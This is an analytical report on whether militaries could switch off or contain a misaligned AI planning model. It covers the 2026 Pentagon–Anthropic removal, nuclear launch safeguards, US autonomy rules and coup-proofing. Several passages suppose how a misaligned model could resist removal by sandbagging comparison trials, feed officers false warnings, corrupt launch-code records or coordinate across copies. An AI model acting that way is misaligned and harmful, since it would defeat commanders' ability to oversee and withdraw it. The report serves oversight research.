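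The survey asked how confident people were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. The question applies widely, but it went only to the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section. None was highly confident, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system had been set up, which is probably right.

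The survey measures opinion, and its respondents were not typical. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, and 93 percent of those who responded had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

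## Withdrawal: whether a military could stop using the system

A commander who learned that her planning model was misaligned could order her staff to stop using it. The last premise of the argument is that the military would not do this, or would do it only after the damage was beyond repair. Being able to switch a system off gives commanders control only if they would know when to do it and their forces could cope without it.

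Let q be the commander's estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned, D the damage it would do if it is misaligned and stays in place, and C the cost of losing its work, which she pays whether or not her suspicion is right. Switching it off is worthwhile when

q > C / D.

Suppose D is 100 and she starts by thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the model is misaligned. As C rises, she needs stronger evidence before she acts:

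| Cost of switching off (C) | She acts once q exceeds | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | About 5 |
| 20 | 20% | About 25 |
| 60 | 60% | About 150 |
| 120 | Never | No evidence is enough |

In the earlier example of attack warnings, each independent alarm was four times as likely if the attack was real. If withdrawal has a cost of 5, two warning signs of that strength would persuade her to stop using the model. If the cost is 60, she would need four. A model that hid its aims well might produce none. If the cost is 120, she would keep the model even if she were certain it was misaligned, because fighting without it would be worse.

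She can lower C by withdrawing the model from only one job or by replacing it with another model. War raises C, but it may raise D just as much.

### Sources of dependence

Decisions that are each reasonable at the time make the system harder to switch off. Maven has already replaced several older systems. Once the contractor stops maintaining an old system and its operators move on, a headquarters cannot quickly bring it back into use.

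Staff cuts also make it harder to stop using the system. If 20 people use software to do work that once took 2,000, they cannot do it without the software, and experienced targeting officers take years to train. The people who stay also lose skills they don't practice. One American official told Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop that team members must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is partly meant to make them learn a new skill, but they would also need to do some work without AI to keep their old ones.

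Classified data makes a military depend more on the platform than on any one model. Maven is valuable partly because it connects to well over a hundred data sources. Switching to a rival platform would mean rebuilding each connection and getting security approval for it, while replacing the language model inside Maven leaves those connections in place.

Funding also commits the military to the system. Maven was due to become a program of record in the defence budget by the end of September 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*. Congress votes on the money each year and could stop it, but units plan their training and equipment around a program they expect to last. Organisations across the department faced an "aggressive" timeline for moving to Maven, according to a DefenseScoop article listed in CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’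 timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A fast move leaves less time to run the old tools alongside the new one.

Some parts of the military still depend little on AI. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about the Pentagon's software, but the comparison also means that many staff still do most of their work themselves and could carry on without AI.

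### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest thing to a test of withdrawal came in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's models removed from its systems during a war. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

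Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The department held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

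On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a *supply-chain risk*, which lets the government shut a company out of defence work over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that these threats conflict, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

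Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing them out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. The 180 days ran out on 2 September.

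### How long removal took

The department missed that date. On 10 September Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, reported in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said that in late September the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth set his deadline and about a month after the 180 days ran out.

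Michael had reason to present the move as nearly complete. Many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were former officials or contractors. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions to other models while some teams kept using older tools that relied on Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

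However, seven months is not necessarily the fastest the department could have managed. Hegseth allowed six months from the start, and few people involved seem to have thought Claude was dangerous. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with the company immediately after the designation. Analysts who like a tool and doubt the reason for removing it have little reason to hurry. The department's analysts might have stopped using Claude much sooner if they had believed it was giving them false intelligence.

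### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that if the department had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

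The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the other law. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case because it did not want judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

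*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the difference. The majority held that the law in the Washington case did not require a hostile motive, so it was enough that Claude might prove unreliable. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

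The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although the Washington ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case.

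### Changing supplier and giving up AI

The department feared a form of blocking in which a model refuses to work in the middle of an operation and people die as a result. Changing supplier does little to prevent this if the fault is in the model itself. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

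The replacements also came with conditions. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department has therefore accepted a supplier whose stated limits are much like Anthropic's, though the contracts may differ in detail.

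The dispute is still good evidence that a large military can replace one supplier's model during a war. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them.

But the conditions were about as favourable as a military could hope for. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude, rival companies were eager to take the work, and the order came from the president. Palantir's platform and its data connections stayed in place, and Claude did nothing to prevent its own removal. A model that resisted removal could have made its replacement look worse, for example by giving its best answers only in side-by-side trials.

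The case does not show whether the Pentagon could do without AI altogether, because the department moved Claude's work to other models rather than back to its staff. The Pentagon would need to be able to work without AI if a model's misalignment came from a training method that several developers shared. Changing suppliers might then replace one misaligned model with another, and the first would stay in use during the change.

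Giving up AI could also mean losing abilities that human staff could not replace. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that excluding Anthropic could harm security, and cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, a Claude model with advanced hacking skills (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The consulting firm Booz Allen says one analyst using Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A commander asked to give up such a model would have to consider whether the enemy had one.

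### Patriot in 2003

Commanders have dropped a distrusted system much faster than that. During the invasion of Iraq, the US military withdrew Patriot after the system shot down a second friendly aircraft on 2 April 2003. Commanders must have acted within days, because Baghdad fell a week later.

The troops had clear evidence in the wreckage of their own aircraft and other means of defence. Coalition fighters controlled the sky and Iraq's air force hardly flew, so the troops gave up little protection against aircraft, though they lost some against missiles. In the formula, q was close to 1 and C was small. If a planning model had quietly weakened a port's defences, there would be no wreckage to identify, and the staff using it might have no other planners to call on.

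Although commanders succeeded in taking Patriot out of use, Paul Scharre of CNAS considers the loss of trust in the system more catastrophic than the shootdowns themselves. Against an enemy with a strong air force, shutting Patriot down might have led to many more deaths than it prevented, and commanders might have kept it running despite the fault.

### Training to fight without networks

Armed forces expect an enemy to cut off their software and prepare for it. Jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons could do this in minutes, whereas the Pentagon took seven months to cut off Claude. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, Daniels (2026) says the American military should presume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Units that can fight without a network can also fight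 with a suspect model switched off. Militaries can also bring back skills they have dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars for some years and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

This is a serious objection to the last premise, but there is little public evidence on how well the training works. Daniels concludes that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops need to trust it at the front. He wants developers to test AI under battlefield conditions that were not in its training, and military schools to teach people when to rely on it. Companies that sell technology to the military helped fund the report, though the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the conclusions.

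Some of the ways militaries prepare for losing their networks add more AI. Daniels describes drones that keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator, and decision-support tools that help troops understand the battle from incomplete information. These would help a cut-off unit survive, but its headquarters could not send it an order to switch them off.

Jamming is also easy to notice, because the screens freeze and everyone changes to the backup, whereas a misaligned model would leave the screens working. Training for lost networks therefore lowers C but does not help q rise when it should. It also lowers C more for a battalion, which can plan a day's fighting on a paper map, than for a theatre headquarters that strikes 340 targets a day and could not keep up that pace by hand.

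A command could measure its dependence on the AI by switching it off without notice during an exercise, leaving the network running, and recording how long the staff took to produce a workable plan. Repeating the test every year would show whether that time was increasing. The test might also show that dependence varies by section, with supply able to manage for a week but targeting for only a morning.

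## Decisions reserved by law and procedure to people

A military doesn't need to switch software off if the software never had a part in the decision. States have tried to guarantee that software stays out of a few decisions through law, drilled procedures, or locks on the weapons themselves. The strongest of these protections cover nuclear weapons.

### How a nuclear order works

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official can veto the order. A military aide stays close by with a case of prepared strike options, and the president keeps a card of codes. To give an order, the president calls the Pentagon's command centre. An officer there reads out a challenge, and the president answers with the matching characters from the card. This exchange produces an *authenticated order*, meaning one with proof that it came from someone entitled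 to give it. The command centre then sends a short coded message to the launch crews, who compare it with codes locked in their safes.

Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers check the launch message and then turn their switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

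A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, amid worries that allied troops or a rogue officer might use a weapon without authorization. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. American submarine missiles have no such lock, but their crews need a code from outside the boat to open the safe that holds a launch key.

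### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem behind these devices as the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never at any other time, and a safeguard that helps meet one requirement tends to make the other harder to meet. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the enabling code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years because commanders feared that a real code might delay a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

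A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that each launch crew has a 1 percent chance of launching without a valid order, and a 1 percent chance of failing to launch when it receives one. Suppose too that the crews act independently. (The numbers are invented, and far too high for real crews.)

| Who can launch | Chance of a launch without a valid order | Chance of no launch after a valid order |
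|---|---|---|
| One crew alone | 1% | 1% |
| Two crews, both needed | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Five crews, any two needed | About 0.1% | About 1 in 20 million |

Requiring a second crew makes an unauthorised launch 100 times less likely but doubles the chance that an authorised launch fails. With spare crews, both are less likely than with a single crew. American land-based missiles use roughly this arrangement. A squadron has five launch centres, and a launch normally requires commands from two of them.

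Most of the benefit of extra crews would disappear if one program checked the message for all of them.

The "never" safeguards protect against a model directing a nuclear launch, and the "always" safeguards protect against it blocking one. To direct a launch, a model would need codes that people keep off ordinary networks, and would have to deceive several officers who have trained for years to check launch orders. Blocking a launch would be easier, because each extra lock is another place where an order can fail. A model with access to the communications system could delay the coded order or corrupt the records of valid codes. States therefore keep several separate ways to reach their nuclear forces, including aircraft, satellites and very low frequency radio.

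Such heavy protection suits a decision that presidents hope never to make. Commanders in the Iran war were striking about 340 targets a day and could not have authenticated each strike with a code from top leadership. A lighter version might be worth having for armed drones. Ground crews could refuse to arm a drone without a code for that mission, and the codes would have to come from a system the planning software could not access.

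### What the locks leave open

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Codes, locks and the two-person rule mostly protect the last function.

Suppose warning screens falsely showed an attack and the president ordered retaliation. Every safeguard would work as designed, since the president's code would be correct, the message would match the codes in the safes, and both officers would turn their switches. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide after the military has detected and assessed it. The options are also written in advance, so whoever prepared them has already shaped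 the choice.

The locks therefore protect the president's formal authority almost completely, but not the president's real authority, which depends on the warning data and on advisers who understand it.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. He was more worried that AI would enter them indirectly, which he thought all but certain. The Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. A Maven detector might report that an enemy's mobile missile launchers had left their base, and that report might reach the president in a briefing that did not mention AI.

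Shanahan acknowledges that AI could also make nuclear war less likely, for example by detecting and tracking missiles more consistently. But he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for a decision or reduces people's role in it.

### Petrov, 1983, and the training program, 1979

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars detected no missiles. He later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

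Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. But his report kept a false warning from going up the chain of command as a real one at a time of great tension between the Soviet Union and the United States.

Stanislav Petrov suspected that the 1983 Soviet missile warning was false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more. A misaligned model that controlled the warning data could show officers the hundreds of missiles they would expect in a real attack.

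An American case is closer to that danger. On 9 November 1979, a training program that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack began running on the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Screens at several headquarters showed a large, realistic attack, so Petrov's reasoning would not have helped. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

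Direct contact worked because the fault was in the central computers and the stations had their own data.

### Rules on AI and nuclear decisions

Some government commitments on human control of nuclear weapons cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the information behind that decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including validating messages from command authorities and requiring human action to carry out the president's decisions.

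| Text | What people are to control | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American paper to the UN, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
| Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, October 2024 | The same actions, for decisions by the president | Yes |
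| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Validating command messages and carrying out the president's decision | No |

The US–China statement and the 2025 act protect people's formal authority. They would rule out letting a machine launch missiles by itself, but they would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a machine's mistaken warning. The statement is also nonbinding, and the act's provision is a declaration of policy with no test for compliance.

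The word "informing" extends the other two texts to real authority, but only weakly. A person who forwards a machine's summary to the president without checking it is still involved in informing the decision. Governments have also found the wording hard to keep. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI contained almost the same phrase, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

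The Biden framework has probably lapsed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text contains nothing on nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex on sensitive matters, which might restore the old rule or a similar one.

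Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. Disclosure would tell advisers when to ask for another source, but it wouldn't give them one. A rule that kept at least one route of warning free of AI, from sensor to adviser, could do more for the president's real authority.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

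The directive does not define "appropriate". Some vagueness is reasonable, because a warship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has less time for judgement than people planning a strike in a city. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the department revised it, but most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks under a person's supervision.

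The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and determine when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

Suppose software flags a truck, an officer taps it on the screen, and a missile homes in on it. The missile is semi-autonomous, so the directive covers its testing and controls. But the software that found the truck may be decision support on a separate platform, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive also does not address whether the officer knew anything about the truck beyond what the screen showed her.

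So the directive secures the officer's formal authority over the target. It also gives her some real authority over the missile by requiring training, displays she can understand, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But it adds little to her real authority over the choice of target, which depends on information from outside the weapon.

The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, although a model could direct cyber operations more easily than most weapons. Language models, for which misalignment is the main concern, also fall mostly outside the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

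One of the directive's rules for weapons would be valuable for planning software. If developers change an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms so much that the weapon no longer fits its approval, it must go through senior review again. The directive requires no such review when a supplier replaces the language model inside a planning tool, so the new model may inherit permissions granted to the old one.

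### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The four officials who carry out the reviews can request a waiver. The requirement for appropriate human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that the weapon meets it.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the department applies any of this. In 2023 a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it used the directive.

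The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about waivers, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Members can then question a waiver, but the requirement covers only weapons and gives the officers using them no more information.

The same act created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to draw up policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Its remit is broad enough to include decision support, but whether it protects anyone's authority to make decisions will depend on the policy it writes.

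### The 2026 revision

Trump's June 2026 memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons, so at least one member of Congress wanted it to cover decision support.

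CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision of the directive should cover the software that commands weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but people still apply the term only to drones and munitions. The paper proposes including any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself. The change would close a gap, because one program may soon assign targets to hundreds of drones. But it would not cover an agent whose recommendations an officer approves, however little the officer knows about them.

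Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and add rules for decision support to the directive. Besides checks on individual targets, they recommend that lawyers review such software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review weapons. Before a war, lawyers could then ask how the software estimates civilian harm, with far more time than they would have during a strike.

The memorandum itself covers every AI system that national security agencies adopt, including decision support. It requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as people's ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. That ability is closer to real authority than a signature. However, the memorandum leaves the methods for testing these qualities to later documents, and it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid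 deployment.

Another clause directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter AI that troops depend on. This protects against a supplier blocking the military's use of its AI, which the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic. The clause does not address a model that degrades its own work.

### Writing the rules into law

The department can rewrite its own directive or waive parts of it, but an act of Congress would be harder to set aside. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

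The bill would also define human judgment in more detail, requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records could help investigators find a pattern of slanted targeting afterwards, but they would be less useful to an officer with a few minutes to decide. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would check the systems, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

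The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is stronger than the 2025 act's statement of policy, but it still protects only formal authority over the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which would have covered the planning behind the president's options, but the committee left it out.

A separate section would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills troops need to keep. It does not regulate weapons, but it may bear more directly on real human authority than the rules on launch decisions do, because officers who have lost the skill to judge a plan cannot meaningfully decide whether to approve it.

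None of this was law by early October. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, Liang reports. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still left open whether the final act would adopt the Senate's plan for a command devoted to autonomous systems.

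## Divided command: separate services, chains and suppliers

Laws and locks protect only a few decisions. A state can also divide its forces so that nobody below its political leader commands all of them. Governments that feared their own generals developed many of these methods, and an AI model that tried to take over a military would face some of the same obstacles as a general attempting a coup.

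### Coup-proofing

Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power in 1970 and was still president in 1999. That year, Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* examined how Asad, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had kept their armies from overthrowing them.

Quinlivan defines *coup-proofing* as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. The three regimes he studies all gave sensitive posts to people with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler, and all divided command. Each built a *parallel military*, a second army that answers to the ruler through its own chain of command instead of through the defence ministry. This army must be able to fight any disloyal unit that gets near the seat of government, but it need not be able to win a civil war. The main garrisons of the Saudi National Guard, for example, stand between the capital and the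 regular army. Each regime also ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported to the ruler separately.

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the regime, although his plot was badly organised and had little political support. The attempt showed the regime the danger of relying on one agency, and Iraq's security agencies multiplied after that.

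According to Quinlivan, plotters who face a parallel military need more units on their side, so they have to send more messages and are more likely to be discovered. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested how such rival forces work, using data from many countries and 16 case studies. She found that they make coups more likely to fail, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Rival forces are not associated with fewer coup attempts, according to a summary from Hamilton College.

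De Bruin's finding matters for AI because copies of one model might need few messages to coordinate. If the regular army and its rival both used that model, the copies could coordinate easily and would have no reason to resist each other. The rival force's soldiers would still have reason to resist, but they would first have to find out what was happening.

Dividing a force can also create new threats. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, a parallel force created to protect the regime. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him, and Rifaat had more troops in Damascus than anyone else. Asad brought in other special units, and the two sides faced each other in the capital for about a month. The standoff ended when Rifaat backed down in a face-to-face meeting.

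Neither Iraq's regime nor Syria's fell to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son in December 2024 after the Syrian army collapsed in under two weeks. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but does not remove the risk of a coup.

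### The price in fighting ability

Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria and Egypt each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt put them in the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Quinlivan recounts that Syria gave them to the units its president trusted and kept those units out of the opening assault. Those units took the tanks into battle later, in desperate attempts to break through. According to the Iraqi army's chief of staff, the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

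*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) explains why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly by comparing how they promote officers, train troops, organize command and handle information. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes two approaches to each. An army built for war promotes capable officers, trains hard, lets field commanders decide, and encourages units to share what they know. A regime that fears a coup may remove officers who win battles, ban live-fire exercises, refer even small decisions to headquarters, and stop officers from talking to one another. Its officers also learn not to report bad news.

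Quinlivan thinks regimes encourage technical expertise because trained officers better understand how risky a coup would be. Talmadge argues that the regimes most afraid of a coup limit expertise because it also makes officers more dangerous to them. In either case, separate reporting lines and poor communication between units would hinder a model trying to control the whole army, but they also hinder the army in battle.

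### The United States

American forces are also divided, though for different reasons. Talmadge places the U.S. military close to the type built for war, because the country's institutions are strong and its leaders have little fear of a coup. The divisions come partly from the Constitution, whose framers distrusted standing armies, and partly from rivalry between the services.

The services train and equip the forces that combatant commanders use, so a model that controlled one headquarters would control only part of what an armoured division needs. This arrangement has led to deaths. In the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, units from different services had never trained together as a complete force. In Grenada in 1983, some Army and Navy units could not talk to each other by radio. Congress responded in 1986 by giving combatant commanders more authority over forces from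 every service.

The National Guard adds a division between the states and the federal government. Guard units normally answer to their state's governor, but the president can call them into federal service. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower took command of the same troops and ordered them to protect the students. A governor can therefore keep Guard units out of a federal operation only until the president lawfully orders them into federal service.

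The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations. In 2002 most of them judged that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose specialists knew the machines involved, thought the tubes were probably meant for something else, and the State Department's small intelligence bureau agreed. Both dissenting agencies were right, but the United States invaded anyway. Having several agencies meant the president could hear a correct dissent, but it could not make him act on it.

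### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party rather than the state. In larger units a military commander shares responsibility with a *political commissar* of equal rank, who oversees loyalty, discipline and party work. Both sit on the unit's party committee, which makes the important decisions. The commander can act alone in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards.

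Pairing a commander with a commissar protects the party against a disloyal general. It would work less well against a misaligned model, because a commissar who reads the same screen as the commander has no better information. The commissar's job is also to judge officers' loyalty, and a plan that removes a port's defences may show no sign of disloyalty.

Talmadge argues that political control does not always ruin an army. In her view, single-party states can be secure enough against coups to build capable forces, and she cites China's successes in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962.

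In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had built a "virtual commander" modelled on human officers. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the researchers confined the program to the laboratory. It took part in war games there, according to BGR's *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander* (2024).

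Chinese officers have since proposed a larger role for AI. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the major general who heads the PLA's army engineering university wants algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The general was arguing for this in a defence journal, so his article isn't evidence of what units do.

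Ean Libya's *«الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتقدم الصفوف.. تحول جذري بالجيش الصيني* makes the weakly sourced claim that China's National University of Defense Technology has built a "digital chief of staff" and is putting it into battalion command systems. In a simulated amphibious landing, the system reportedly decided 43 percent faster than experienced officers, with accuracy above 90 percent. Only five officers took part, and the figures appear to come from the developers. If the report is right, software now does staff work in some Chinese units without formally commanding them, as it does in American ones.

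PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, still publishes articles asserting that commanders have final authority over AI-enabled operations. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched its archive for the War on the Rocks article *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* and found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase reflects more writing about AI. The newspaper's articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this assertion rose only from about 5% to about 6%.

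China's supply of experienced commanders has shrunk. In January 2026 it announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. That left the commission with two members, Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, which summarises Lim's essay, reports that the department that runs the commissars has only an acting head and that, by one estimate, only about a fifth of the army's key posts have permanent holders.

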